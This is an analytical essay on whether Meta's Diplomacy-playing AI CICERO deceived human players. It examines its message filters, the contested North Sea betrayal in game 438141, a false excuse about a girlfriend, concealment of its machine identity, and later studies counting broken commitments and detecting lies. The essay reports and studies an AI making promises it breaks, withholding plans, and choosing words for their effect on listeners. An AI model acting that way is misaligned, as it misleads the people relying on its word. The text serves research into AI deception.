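An expert who reviewed the filter's decisions in five games between copies of CICERO found that most of the messages it blocked were not clear contradictions, and many were just vague or badly written. The researchers found no case in which it had blocked a contradiction that would have helped CICERO. This supports Goff's description of the false messages as accidents, since messages that served a hidden strategy should have helped at least occasionally.

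### Choosing words for their effect

Conditioning messages on the real plan could hurt CICERO's play by warning a player of an attack. Brown and colleagues compare this to announcing "rock" before a game of rock-paper-scissors. To prevent it, they built a second filter that scored each message by what it was likely to make the listener do.

CICERO drafted eight messages. For each one, it predicted how the listener would move after reading it, and calculated its expected score from playing its planned orders against that response. In most cases the choice of message made little difference, and the filter discarded nothing. When the best and worst messages differed by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, CICERO discarded the three lowest-scoring messages and chose at random from the other five.

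The researchers set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. When it applied, it rejected the bottom three of eight candidate messages. A random choice would have picked one of those three in three-eighths of cases, so the filter changed roughly 6% of all messages. In tests on 127 situations, experts who had a preference favoured the messages it kept over those it rejected 62% of the time. The filter was a way to avoid blunders, not to find the most persuasive message.

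Still, CICERO discarded true statements because of how the listener would respond. That can be compatible with honesty, since an honest negotiator also chooses which facts to mention, and Diplomacy players don't expect to hear a rival's whole plan. If CICERO tells Germany that it will support a German attack, and Germany attacks as a result, the message worked because Germany believed something true.

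Now suppose CICERO, as England, plans to take Belgium from France. Saying "I'm moving to Belgium" would score badly because France would defend it. A question about Italy's intentions might score well by drawing a French army south. The question is not a lie, but it succeeds only because France doesn't know about the attack. The filter predicts the listener's response on the assumption that the listener doesn't know CICERO's orders. It doesn't check whether that response depends on a mistake, so it treats this kind of success the same as any other.

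An illustration in Bakhtin and colleagues' paper shows how much a message can leave out. CICERO, playing England, writes to its neighbours under several different plans. In one, it sends an army to Norway and also makes an aggressive move against Russia in the Barents Sea. It tells Germany about both moves, but asks Russia only whether it would mind an English army in Norway. CICERO sends Russia exactly the same message under another plan that has no move to the Barents Sea. The message contains nothing false, but it could not have alerted Russia to the threat.

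This is mostly concealment, though a polite question about Norway could also make Russia feel safer than it should. That would resemble Mary's true but misleading answer about Valentino's illness. The definition that Sahbane and colleagues applied to their war game also requires a deceiver to intend to influence the other side's decision. The value filter, which has no counterpart in DeepNash, provides unusually direct evidence about intent because it rejects messages for their predicted effect on the listener's moves.

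Goff told Vice that CICERO had learned "on its own" not to volunteer information, but would usually answer honestly if asked about its plans. It is doubtful that CICERO learned this on its own, since the team built a filter to stop it from volunteering information. It may well have usually answered honestly when asked, because a direct question makes it harder to write a sensible reply about something else. But the design did not guarantee an answer, and the filter could have removed the frankest answers.

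### What the design left uncovered

CICERO's controls dealt with the moves it was planning for the current turn. It could mislead people in several other ways.

The most important gap is that CICERO could later change its plan. Nothing required it to keep a promise or to tell the other player when it had dropped one. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later essay, treats this as a loophole and gives the example of two people who agree to share a flat, one of whom then gets a dream job in another town. Backing out is forgivable if that person says so at once, but much less so if they stay silent for weeks. The essay argues that intentions have to be fairly stable to count as intentions, and that CICERO's could change from one message to the next.

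A sincere promise can give CICERO a reason to break it. Suppose CICERO expects to score 16% by supporting England and 15% by attacking, so it offers support and plans to give it. England replies that its fleet will leave home waters, which raises CICERO's estimates to 17% for supporting and 19% for attacking. With the probabilities used earlier (80% for support and 2% for an attack), consistency with the dialogue is worth only 1.1 points, less than the 2 points gained by attacking, so CICERO attacks. Every message matched CICERO's plan when it was sent, but England lost its home waters because it believed the offer of support.

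The writer Gwern made this point more generally soon after the announcement, in a passage that *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes. He argued that honesty is "a system-level property" and that honest components can add up to deceptive behaviour. He also suggested that training could have favoured statements that later produced chances to betray someone. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* replies that the dialogue model was not part of the self-play training, which makes this less likely. The example of England and its fleet could still arise without such training, because it needs only a planner that searches for the best move and gives little weight to CICERO's earlier messages.

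CICERO also had little ability to judge how a betrayal would hurt it later. Bakhtin and colleagues state that it did not model how its dialogue might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The model that estimated CICERO's future score used the board and recent moves but none of the conversations, so whether an attack broke a promise made no difference to the estimate.

CICERO's promises about later turns were even less connected to its plans. To save time, it planned only the current turn and took its intents for future turns from a model that imitated people. When it wrote that it would help somebody next year, it was saying what a human player might have said in its position. Its planner had not chosen that move and would start afresh when that turn came. Such a promise was not premeditated deception, because CICERO had no plan to break it.

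Intents also covered only the moves of CICERO and the player it was addressing. The researchers considered including other players' moves, but those were harder to label and to plan. If CICERO told Austria what Russia had said or was about to do, the language model could draw on the board and the conversations, but no intent kept the claim accurate. Intents didn't cover CICERO's reasons for its moves either. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* describes a game in which CICERO, as Turkey, said it was moving a fleet into the Black Sea to support a human player's attack on Romania. The move was real, but the explanation made little sense because CICERO was already supporting the attack from Bulgaria.

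CICERO could also make false statements about itself, because its language model had picked up human small talk about time zones, earlier games and internet trouble. Brown and colleagues blocked about 100 words and phrases to prevent this, but the filter could not catch everything. They also did not tell players that CICERO was a program, both to see whether it could pass as human and to keep the test fair, since some players in earlier experiments without dialogue had tried to find the program in order to attack it. These reasons are understandable for a research team, but they mean that calling CICERO "honest" never covered whether it was a person or a program.

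Finally, CICERO could stay silent. A separate model determined whether to send a message, without access to CICERO's intents. The researchers added a rule that CICERO should try to write to a player whenever its initial plan involved cooperating with them, but no such rule for players it planned to attack. In the first two years of a game, CICERO also tried to write to everyone each turn. After that, a player could go without a message because CICERO did not plan to cooperate with them.

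### The honesty the design could support

The strongest feature of CICERO's design was its use of the same plan for its moves and its messages. Brown and colleagues write that the planner chose a single action for CICERO to avoid inconsistency between what it said and what it did. A dishonest design could have chosen one set of moves to play and another to talk about. Apart from short delays between machines, CICERO based its messages on the moves it would have played if the turn had ended then.

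This supports the limited claim that when CICERO described its own moves for the current turn, it usually described moves its planner had recently chosen. If we treat those moves as what CICERO believed it would do, its statements about them were generally sincere, and the exceptions look more like errors than lies. That is close to what Lewis wrote, and it fits the paper's phrase "largely honest" if honesty means not saying what one believes to be false.

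It doesn't support the stronger language in Meta's video, or Vice's flat statement that "Cicero does not lie". It also doesn't rule out deception as Park and colleagues define it, since a program that regularly wins trust and then finds a better move could systematically produce false beliefs without planning to. Park and colleagues also argue that changes of plan cannot explain every case in the transcripts.

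## Whether CICERO planned its lies

Park and colleagues' strongest example comes from game 438141 of the online league, in which CICERO played France. By their account, CICERO agreed with Germany to attack England, then promised to protect England, and then told Germany that they were ready. If that is right, it is hard to see how CICERO could have meant its promise and later changed its mind. The other three incidents they describe are easier to explain without planning.

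### The four cases

In game 438141, where people played both Germany and England, CICERO asked Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, the region off England's east coast, and they decided to invade it. CICERO then promised to defend England if anyone invaded that region. Once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack, adding, "England thinks I'm supporting him". Park and colleagues give the sequence of the messages but do not say which orders the three players then submitted. League players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, so the exchange took at most five minutes if it all happened in one turn.

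In another example from the same game, CICERO agreed with England on a demilitarised zone, a region both sides promise to stay out of. Soon afterwards, it proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England.

In a different game, CICERO played Austria and attacked Russia after agreeing not to. The person playing Russia asked why CICERO had "stabbed" them, which is the players' word for betrayal. CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take "the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then stab Austria.

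The last incident, which did not involve a military promise, began when CICERO's infrastructure failed for ten minutes. When CICERO returned to the game, a player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

### The argument for premeditation

Park and colleagues count a commitment as honest only if the speaker means it when making it and later acts on it. A player who sincerely promises support and later drops the plan fails only the second requirement.

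The demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia are both broken commitments, but nothing in the published exchanges shows that CICERO was planning to attack when it made either agreement. Park and colleagues call the first of these a betrayal and use "premeditated deception" only for the North Sea case. Their argument there has four premises:

1. CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea.
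2. After that, it promised England that it would defend the North Sea.
3. When England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack.
4. A player who has arranged an attack, and then promises to defend the victim against it, does not mean the promise.

"AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" concludes that CICERO never intended to keep its word to England. It argues that a change of mind can't explain the betrayal, because CICERO allied with England only after planning with Germany to betray England.

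The transcript supports the first three premises. The fourth would be safe to assume about most people, who would still remember the deal with Germany and intend to carry it out when they wrote to England a minute later. It is much less safe to assume about CICERO, which recalculated its moves as it sent and received messages. CICERO took the deal into account as part of the conversation, but the deal did not commit it to a plan.

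CICERO also had many chances to change course. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. A full league game had 16 turns with negotiation, so this is about 18 messages a turn, or one about every 16 seconds.

### Other ways to get the same messages

CICERO may have changed its plan twice. It may have first planned to attack England, then switched to supporting England after a message from England made cooperation look better. Its promise of support would have been sincere. England's reply, or another message from Germany, could later have made the attack look better again. The second switch is easy to believe, because an England that trusts France may leave itself open to attack. The first switch is more doubtful, and whether it is plausible depends on what England wrote.

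A delay between CICERO's machines could have had a similar effect. Because a separate machine handled each conversation, the one writing to England could have sent a promise of support after the deal with Germany, using a plan made before it. Messages took 10 to 30 seconds to generate, so this explanation works best if the promise followed the deal within about half a minute. Brown and colleagues add that the machines could reuse a plan for several messages when nothing new came in, which might lengthen the delay.

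A third possibility is that CICERO was still planning to attack and its language model wrote a message that contradicted the plan. In testing, the filter for such contradictions missed about a third of them. The mistake was also more likely here because the language model had learned from people's messages, and people who are about to attack someone seldom say so. The model could see all of CICERO's conversations, including the one with Germany, and may have learned the human habit of reassuring a neighbour just after agreeing to attack them.

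This explanation gives Meta only a limited defense, because CICERO would still have promised to defend England while planning to attack it, which would make the promise false from the start. If correct, the explanation shows only that CICERO didn't choose the promise because it would mislead England. It also conflicts with Andrew Goff's statement, in the question session that MetaAI_Official hosted, that CICERO meant its messages when it sent them.

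Finally, the promise may have been about a later turn. CICERO planned only the current turn, so it could promise future help without any plan to give or withhold it. The offer to defend England "if anyone invaded" sounds open-ended, but Diplomacy players submit their orders simultaneously, so France would have had to order the defence on the same turn as the attack. If Germany was due to attack on the current turn, the promise covered that turn too.

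This last explanation fits the demilitarised zone and the pact with Russia better. In both cases, CICERO promised how it would behave over several turns, but it had no plan beyond one turn.

The order of the messages rules out only the simplest defence, that CICERO made a sincere promise and then changed its mind once. Park and colleagues' summary of the case makes a stronger claim, that CICERO planned in advance to build a fake alliance so that England would leave itself undefended. The order of the messages does not establish this. CICERO's planner searched for good moves and did not plan a series of conversations, so it could not have decided to make a deal with Germany, then win England's trust, then report back to Germany. At most, CICERO could favour a single message because of how the listener would probably respond, using the filter that discarded drafts likely to hurt its score.

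That filter could still have helped produce a lie that looked deliberate. If CICERO was planning to attack England, a frank draft would have scored badly because it would have encouraged England to defend itself. A reassuring draft might have survived because it left England exposed. That would be much closer to a planned lie than to a random slip by the language model, even though the plan would have covered only one message.

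### The evidence that could decide it

The best evidence would be the plan behind each message. If Meta kept a log of those plans and when each machine computed them, it could settle most of the dispute about game 438141. The times matter because the argument that CICERO's plan was out of date depends on whether seconds or minutes passed between the deal and the promise.

Other researchers can also rerun the program. ALLAN-DIP's *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, a modified copy of Meta's code, includes records of CICERO's games and instructions for downloading and running the trained models. Its owners made it read-only in March 2026, but the code remains public. Because each explanation predicts a different result, a researcher could test them by recreating the board and conversations from just before the promise to England and running the planner many times.

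| Explanation | CICERO's plan when it wrote to England | What reruns should show |
|---|---|---|
| It changed its plan twice | Defend England | The planner usually favours defence just before the promise and attack just before the last message to Germany |
| One machine had an old plan | Defend England on one machine, attack on another | The promise becomes rare once every machine has the latest messages |
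| The language model made a mistake | Attack England | Many drafts promise support despite the planned attack, and some pass the filter |
| The promise was about a later turn | Attack England now, help it later | The moves supplied for future turns include help for England |
| CICERO favoured the promise because it misled England | Attack England | The scoring filter discards franker drafts and keeps reassuring ones |

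Researchers could also test whether the promise was part of a plot by deleting the deal with Germany from CICERO's conversations and seeing how often it still promised to defend England. If it made the promise just as often, the deal probably didn't influence it. If the promise became much rarer, and CICERO was planning to attack England when it made the promise, that would be good evidence that the language model had learned to reassure players it had just agreed to attack.

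Because CICERO samples its messages at random, reruns can show how likely each explanation is but not which one was true in the original game. Recreating the delays would also mean running several machines at once, and Brown and colleagues used eight graphics processors in each.

### When changing one's mind is a poor excuse

Even if CICERO's plan changed between messages, that may be a weak defence. On the most charitable reading, "England thinks I'm supporting him" innocently describes a belief England had formed from CICERO's previous plan. Few people would accept this excuse from a human player. Someone who sincerely changes their mind about a promise can tell the person they made it to, but CICERO told only Germany.

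This is a good objection to calling CICERO honest, but it concerns what happened after the promise and doesn't show that the promise was false when CICERO made it. By its last message to Germany, CICERO had said that England was relying on its support. Nothing in the published account suggests that it then corrected England. If CICERO was planning to attack by then, it was leaving England with a false belief created by its own promise, and its partner's plan depended on that belief.

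It is less clear that CICERO did this on purpose. No part of the system checked whether earlier promises were still true, and the part that decided when to send messages had no information about CICERO's plans. The remark about England might also have been something human players often write when they conspire. But a player who relies on CICERO's word is equally exposed whether the program intended to deceive them or changed its plans without telling them. The objection therefore succeeds if the question is whether people could trust CICERO.

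### Two examples from 40 games

CICERO sent 5,277 messages in the league, and Park and colleagues discuss only a few. They write that they found "numerous examples of deception" in the game records, but they do not give a rate or compare the promises CICERO broke with those it kept. They credit the exchange with Russia and the message about the girlfriend to other people's posts. The other two examples come from their own reading of the transcripts, and both are from the same game.

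Park and colleagues also went looking for deception. Aron reports in *AI already ‘skilled’ at deception; should we be worried?* that they started examining the data after Park found Meta's sentence about honesty "suspiciously rosy and overconfident". Suspicion is a good reason to check a claim, but examples that critics have searched for tell us little about how common the behaviour was.

Some bad examples were to be expected. If the finished program contradicted its plans as often as the early version Meta tested, roughly 50 contradictory messages would have got past the filter in the league. The 40 games, with 16 turns and six opponents each, also provided up to 3,840 separate conversations to search, counting each opponent on each turn. A few could look like plots even if CICERO never planned one.

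The public records are also incomplete, because they include only conversations with players who agreed to publication. Players whom CICERO had betrayed may have been less willing to agree, or keener to have the betrayal seen, so the gaps could bias the sample in either direction. An AFP report in the Taipei Times (2024) nevertheless says that Park and colleagues dug into "the full dataset".

How Park and colleagues selected their examples matters more for some of their claims than for others. Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's developers, had tweeted that it was designed never to backstab intentionally, and one clear case of an intentional backstab would be enough to show that the design had failed. But in their online summary, Park, Goldstein and colleagues conclude from the logs that CICERO "has learned to systematically deceive other players". Supporting that claim requires counting how often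 CICERO deceived players, which Wongkamjan and colleagues later attempted in new games.

They also say that repeated deception helped CICERO win game 438141, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. That may be true, but CICERO was a strong player and could have won without deceiving England. To find out, researchers would have to replay the game many times from just before the promise, with and without it.

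### Meta's reply, and whether any of this matters

Meta did not contest the claim about CICERO's deceptions when AFP asked about it in May 2024, though that isn't the same as admitting it. According to the Taipei Times, the company said that CICERO was "purely a research project", that its models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and that Meta had no plans to use the research in its products. The statement addressed concerns about Meta's products but not the criticism of its paper, and it left open whether Meta still considered CICERO "largely honest".

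Other researchers thought the survey made too much of behaviour that the game allows. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study claims current AI systems are already capable of tricking and manipulating* (2024), Michael Rovatsos, a professor of AI at the University of Edinburgh, points out that backstabbing is as common in Diplomacy as bluffing is in poker. He objects to words such as "betrayal". He says AI systems have no concept of deception and no intention to deceive, and that they optimise their behaviour using whatever options their designers leave open.

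Daniel Chávez Heras of King's College London makes a related point but directs it at Meta. He thinks systems like CICERO were performing as they were supposed to, in settings where deception can be an advantage. He was surprised that the designers "did not see or want to see" that this might happen. He asks which was more deceptive, the program or the company that tried to persuade people that CICERO wouldn't lie to win.

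Rovatsos is right that breaking a promise in Diplomacy doesn't wrong anyone the way breaking a contract might. But the game's rules matter less to the question of what CICERO learned, because its developers tried to make it more honest than the rules required. Heba Sailem, also of King's College London, worries that a system may develop deceptive strategies even when its training is meant to prevent them. CICERO is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because Meta tried to keep its messages consistent with its current plans but never trained it to keep its promises. Its broken promises therefore don't show that training for promise-keeping failed.

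Park told AFP that people can reasonably dismiss such cases as trivial only if they think AI systems' ability to deceive will stay at around its current level. That is a reason to study deception in AI, but it doesn't make the North Sea case any clearer.

### The girlfriend and the hidden program

Park and colleagues call the message about the girlfriend a "bald-faced lie". It was false and could have misled the player who read it. But on the usual definition, a lie also requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, and there is little sign that CICERO had any belief on the subject. Its language model received the board, the conversations, the planned moves and the time since the last message. These inputs could show that there had been a long gap, but not that the servers had failed.

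The message about a girlfriend looks more like an invented detail than a planned lie. People who disappear from an online game often explain themselves, and the model had learned from their explanations. Brown and colleagues' block list for such inventions included "timezone" and "internet". In a sample of 1,330 drafts from CICERO's first 15 official games against people, the list blocked ten. The message evidently got past whatever safeguards were in place at the time.

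Park and colleagues suggest that the message may have helped CICERO by making the player more confident that it was human. That is possible, but it wouldn't show that CICERO sent the message because it would help. CICERO learned its small talk by imitation and was not rewarded for convincing people that it had a private life. The scoring filter could in principle have ranked one excuse above another, but only if it predicted that the excuse would change the other player's moves.

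CICERO's explanation to Russia raises a similar doubt. Its language model was given the moves the planner had chosen but not the reasons for them, and Brown and colleagues say that it had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of moves. They trained one of the filters on made-up reasons, generated after words such as "because". CICERO's claim that it had feared a Russian attack may therefore have been a plausible guess about its own behaviour. Researchers could check what probability the planner assigned to such an attack. Until they do, the reply is poor evidence of CICERO's motives, whether one reads it as an honest explanation or a cover story.

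The researchers had already arranged for CICERO's opponents not to know that they were facing a program, so the belief that it was human did not depend on an excuse about a phone call. The webDiplomacy site told its users that it took part in AI research and that some types of game included AI players, but nobody told CICERO's opponents that it was in their games. Players could not see one another's usernames during play.

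The researchers kept CICERO's identity secret to see whether it could pass as a person and to keep the comparison with human players fair, since people behave differently towards a machine. Bakhtin and colleagues found no message sent during the 40 games that suggested a player believed they were talking to an AI. One player said in a chat after a game that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread. After the study, the researchers told all the participants about CICERO, asked for permission to publish their conversations and offered them ways to contact the team. The site's community had been "extremely receptive" to the researchers, according to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*.

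These are respectable reasons for a blind test, and telling people afterwards was right. But the secrecy weakens the defence that every player had accepted the possibility of lies. Rovatsos thinks backstabbing is fair play in Diplomacy, but that people who play against an AI should know it can bluff them too. CICERO's opponents knew another player might betray them, but not that the player might be a program.

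## How often CICERO broke its word

In the new games that Wongkamjan and colleagues organised, CICERO broke its word less often per message than people did. Most of that difference disappears when we count broken promises per player, because CICERO sends so many messages.

### Games against a known machine

The researchers ran 24 games, in which people filled 69 seats and copies of CICERO filled the other 99. Each game had two to four human players, who earned at least $70 for about three hours' play. A game usually lasted 14 turns, with ten minutes of negotiation in each. The players knew they would face a program, but not which opponents it controlled.

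Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered the moves they were planning. They marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed which opponents were machines. CICERO sent 20,270 of the 27,665 messages in the games, and people sent the other 7,395.

CICERO won 20 of the games, but its advantage varied by country. It finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres as Austria, compared with 1.0 for human players, and 4.1 as Italy, compared with 3.9 for human players.

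### Turning messages into moves

To check whether players kept their word, the researchers had to work out which moves each message promised. This was hard because a message such as "I will support you there" doesn't specify a unit or a place. They used abstract meaning representation, a standard way of writing a sentence's meaning in a form computers can read. Annotators who could see the board and knew who was speaking translated 8,878 utterances into this form, about half of which contained no planned move. The researchers then trained a program to do the same for new messages. Its score for agreement with the annotators rose from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100.

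A player makes a commitment by announcing a move or by agreeing to someone else's proposal. Let *a* be a move that player *i* has promised player *j*, and let A<sub>i</sub> be the set of orders that *i* finally submits. The formula for a broken commitment is:

BC(*a*, A<sub>i</sub>) = 1 if *a* ∉ A<sub>i</sub>, and 0 otherwise

The formula counts broken commitments regardless of why the player broke them. Suppose Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then goes to Denmark instead to defend itself against France. That counts as a broken commitment even if Germany meant what it said. Wongkamjan and colleagues call it deception if Germany doesn't tell England about the change, since England may act on the agreement. It would not be deception under the usual definition, which requires intent. The count therefore includes both premeditated lies and changes of mind. The researchers logged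 CICERO's initial plans, which might have helped separate the two, but used them to measure persuasion.

### The counts, per message and per player

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to humans | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| Humans to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Humans to humans | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

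Per message, CICERO broke its word to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other. (The message counts in the table add up to 41 more than the overall total; the paper gives both.)

These counts come from an unreliable detector. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found 28 lies. The detector caught 20 of them, a recall of 0.71, but it also flagged 19 messages that the experts thought were honest, so its precision was only 0.51. In one false alarm, Italy promised to retreat from Serbia if another player dislodged its unit there, and the detector classified this as a promise to move to Serbia.

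About half of the broken commitments in the table may therefore be false alarms. Correcting for them could widen the gap between CICERO and people. If the detector wrongly flags 0.4% of all honest messages, as it did in the experts' sample, the corrected rates are about 0.5% for CICERO's messages to people, 1.2% for people's messages to CICERO and 1.6% for messages between people. But the experts' check pooled messages from people and from CICERO, so it can't show whether the detector makes more mistakes on CICERO's messages or on people's.

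The detector also misses some kinds of betrayal. If Italy accepts an alliance with Turkey while secretly planning to turn on it, Italy has not promised a specific move, so there is nothing to check. The detector looks back only one message, so it misses agreements that emerge from a long discussion. In one such exchange, Germany agreed with France to keep their border clear, then moved into the Ruhr. The detector might also have missed a similar betrayal in the league transcripts, where CICERO broke an agreement to keep a zone demilitarised.

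A bigger problem for the comparison is that CICERO sent an average of 205 messages per seat, while people sent 107. Many messages promise nothing, so a player can lower their rate of broken commitments per message just by chatting more. Per seat, CICERO broke about 1.3 commitments and people broke about 1.4. CICERO broke 53 commitments to people, and those people broke 63 to CICERO. A difference that small could easily be chance.

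Counting per seat isn't ideal either, since a player who makes more promises has more to break. *Democratizing Diplomacy* uses a better measure for language models, the share of promises broken. If CICERO's extra messages contained many promises, it kept a larger share of its promises than people did, and the per-message figures are a fair guide. If the extra messages were mostly small talk, it was no more reliable than its opponents. The study gives good reason to think that CICERO kept its promises about specific moves at least roughly as well as people did, but weaker evidence that it kept them better.

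At a rate of 0.76%, about 40 of CICERO's messages in the 2022 league would have been flagged as broken commitments. Allowing for the detector's errors, the real number would be perhaps 30. That many would give critics examples even if CICERO broke its word no more often than the people it played.

### How often people lie to each other

People in ordinary Diplomacy games lie in about one message in twenty. In 2020 Denis Peskov and colleagues published 12 games between people who had marked their own lies. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Should I Trust You?* that 842 of the 17,289 messages (4.9%) were lies. They sorted the lies by keyword and found that about a third concerned moves. The rest included false excuses and false claims of friendship or ignorance. A detector that compares promises with orders would miss most of these.

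In the 2024 games, people marked 273 of their messages to CICERO and 45 of their messages to other humans as lies. The paper reports these as 3.7% and 0.6%, but both are percentages of all the messages people sent. As percentages of the messages sent to each audience, they are 5.3% and 2.0%. People still lied more to CICERO, but by a factor of less than three instead of six.

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to CICERO because they thought it would not hold a grudge. Judging by the 2020 figures, though, people lied to CICERO about as often as they lie to each other in all-human games, and were unusually honest with the few other humans at the table. The humans may have seen one another as natural allies against the machines. The comparison is rough because the later study used a slightly broader definition of a lie, though that should have raised its figures.

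CICERO could not mark its own lies, so there is no matching figure for it. The study's conclusion that people were more deceptive than CICERO therefore depends on the broken commitments, which are a poor guide to lying. People marked 75 of their own messages as lies in a sample of 1,611. Experts agreed with the senders about only three of these, and identified 13 other lies that the senders had not marked. One player wrote "Yeah I am holding London", marked it as true, and then moved the army to Edinburgh. People also change their minds after making promises, so Meta's explanation of CICERO's broken promises fits some human ones too.

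Counting messages also makes betrayal look rarer than it feels to the players. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) studied alliances in 249 online games with 145,000 messages. It identified friends and enemies from the players' orders alone. Two players counted as friends if they had repeatedly supported each other's units, and a betrayal was a friendship that ended in at least two hostile acts. A friendship that had lasted two seasons had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for one that had lasted ten or more. Friends were about five times as likely to become enemies as enemies were to become friends.

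The victims did not expect to be betrayed, since they were still helping their betrayers just beforehand. There were faint signs in the players' messages. Future betrayers were more positive than players in comparable friendships that lasted, and they talked less about future plans than their victims did. A program using such cues identified the friendships that would end in betrayal with 57% accuracy, compared with 52% for guessing.

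This method could fill the largest gap in the evidence about CICERO. It needs no parser, and it measures broken alliances, which the commitment detector can't. Researchers could use it to count how often CICERO attacked players it had been exchanging support with, and compare that with how often people do the same in similar positions.

### Why people distrusted CICERO

Players suspected that 14.4% of the messages they received from CICERO were lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other humans. They were bad at spotting lies. Only five of the 162 human messages they suspected were among the 45 that the senders had marked as lies.

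The study offers some evidence that players were also wrong about CICERO. Experts reviewed 1,868 messages that people had received from CICERO or from other people, and agreed with only five of the players' 289 suspicions. But the same kind of review confirmed just three of 75 lies that people had admitted to. The experts evidently used a narrow standard, so some of the other 284 suspicions may have had some basis.

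Part of the explanation may be that players trusted an opponent less once they had decided it was a program. They knew they were facing a machine and could usually tell which opponents it controlled. Their guesses scored an average of 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end of the game, on a measure that combines precision and recall and on which 1 is perfect. USC Viterbi states that people lied more to CICERO once they recognised it, which would fit, but the published figures compare messages by recipient, not by whether they were sent before or after recognition.

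People also had reasons to distrust CICERO besides broken promises about moves, such as its doubtful explanations and invented small talk. A player who receives a message that makes no sense on the current board may well mark it as a lie. In a survey after the games, 45% of responses agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, compared with only 17% for the AI players. Losing probably added to the distrust, since a friendly message looks suspicious in hindsight if its sender is now taking your territory.

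The researchers could test how much the "machine" label mattered because they recorded players' guesses about whether CICERO was human. Prejudice would explain much of the suspicion if players suspected CICERO's messages much less while they thought it was human, but if they were just as suspicious, the messages themselves were probably the cause.

CICERO had trouble getting people to do what it wanted. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a suggestion as persuasive if the listener made the suggested move and had not planned it before the negotiation. People and CICERO each tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. CICERO's attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when people tried to persuade each other and 8.6% when people tried to persuade CICERO.

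### Whether its talk helped it win

CICERO's poor record at persuasion makes it less likely that deceit explains its victories. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested more directly how much its messages helped, using 180 games between copies of CICERO. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four played in silence. In a third of the games, those three had CICERO's full language ability. In another third, they could send only messages about moves. In the rest, they sent random messages from old Diplomacy games, matched by year and by the countries of the sender and recipient.

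The researchers then estimated how much the type of message and the choice of country each affected a player's final number of supply centres. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Messages about moves only, the best kind of communication, added 0.2 centres compared with random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Full language did no better. If CICERO did about as well with messages unrelated to its plans, it can't have relied much on carefully chosen lies.

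The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about games with people. First, the results don't rule out an advantage of 0.9 centres, which would matter because players average just under five each. Second, all the listeners were copies of CICERO, which seldom follow suggestions. In the games with people, one copy persuaded another only 7.0% of the time. People were somewhat easier to persuade, so talking may help CICERO more against them. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned a better test, with five to ten games against people in which CICERO would be limited to messages about moves.

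*We need to talk about Cicero* takes the opposite view. It argues that a Diplomacy player who occasionally deceives will beat one who never does, and that because CICERO won so often, its mix of honesty and deceit must have been close to the best possible. The first claim is plausible, but the second doesn't follow, because a program that is good enough at tactics can win with mediocre diplomacy. CICERO's developers also didn't train its language model to win, so there is little reason to expect its rate of deceit to be close to optimal.

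A false promise at the right moment could still decide a single game without much affecting the average over many games. Park and colleagues believe one decided game 438141.

### Offers that are too good to be true

CICERO's estimates of how much each set of moves is worth make it a strong player, and they can also help to catch liars. In the 2025 paper, Wongkamjan and colleagues used these estimates to examine proposals in which one player asks another to make a particular move. They looked for three signs of a confidence trick, which they call bait, switch and edge.

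Let *i* be the player who receives the proposal and *j* the player who makes it. Their proposed moves are â<sub>i</sub> and â<sub>j</sub>. The recipient's original plan is a<sub>i</sub>, and a<sub>j</sub> is what the proposer might do instead of keeping the promise. CICERO's estimate of each player's future score is u. Then:

- Bait = u<sub>i</sub>(â<sub>i</sub>, â<sub>j</sub>) − u<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>, â<sub>j</sub>), the recipient's gain from accepting an honest offer.
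- Switch = u<sub>i</sub>(â<sub>i</sub>, â<sub>j</sub>) − u<sub>i</sub>(â<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>), the recipient's loss if they accept and the proposer breaks the promise.
- Edge = u<sub>j</sub>(â<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>) − u<sub>j</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>), the proposer's gain from having the recipient fall for it.

Suppose England offers to support Germany's move into Sweden. Germany expects to score 18% if both keep to the deal and 15% if it ignores the offer, so the bait is 3 points. If Germany goes to Sweden and England attacks it, Germany expects 11%, so the switch is 7 points. England would score 20% by attacking if Germany had gone to Sweden and 17% if it had not, so England's edge is 3 points. Germany should be wary, because the offer is attractive and England would gain from breaking it.

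The researchers trained a classifier on these three numbers and the text of each message. They tested it on 1,000 messages from the 2020 games, 80 of which were lies. It flagged 20 messages and was right about 19, a precision of 0.95, but it missed 61 lies, so its recall was 0.24. Of the lies it missed, 41 did not propose a move, and the three numbers can't be calculated without one. When the researchers corrected the parser's mistakes by hand, recall rose to 0.30.

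For comparison, they used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, to judge the messages with the help of CICERO's predictions. It labeled 45.5% of them deceptive. Fewer than one in ten of those were lies, barely better than picking messages at random. A current model would probably do better, so this is a weak test of what language models can do without the three signs.

The classifier also flagged 1.4% of the messages in a much larger collection of games from Meta. Human reviewers compared the flagged promises with the senders' orders and confirmed 73% of them. The results don't separate CICERO's messages from people's, so they don't help estimate how often CICERO broke its word.

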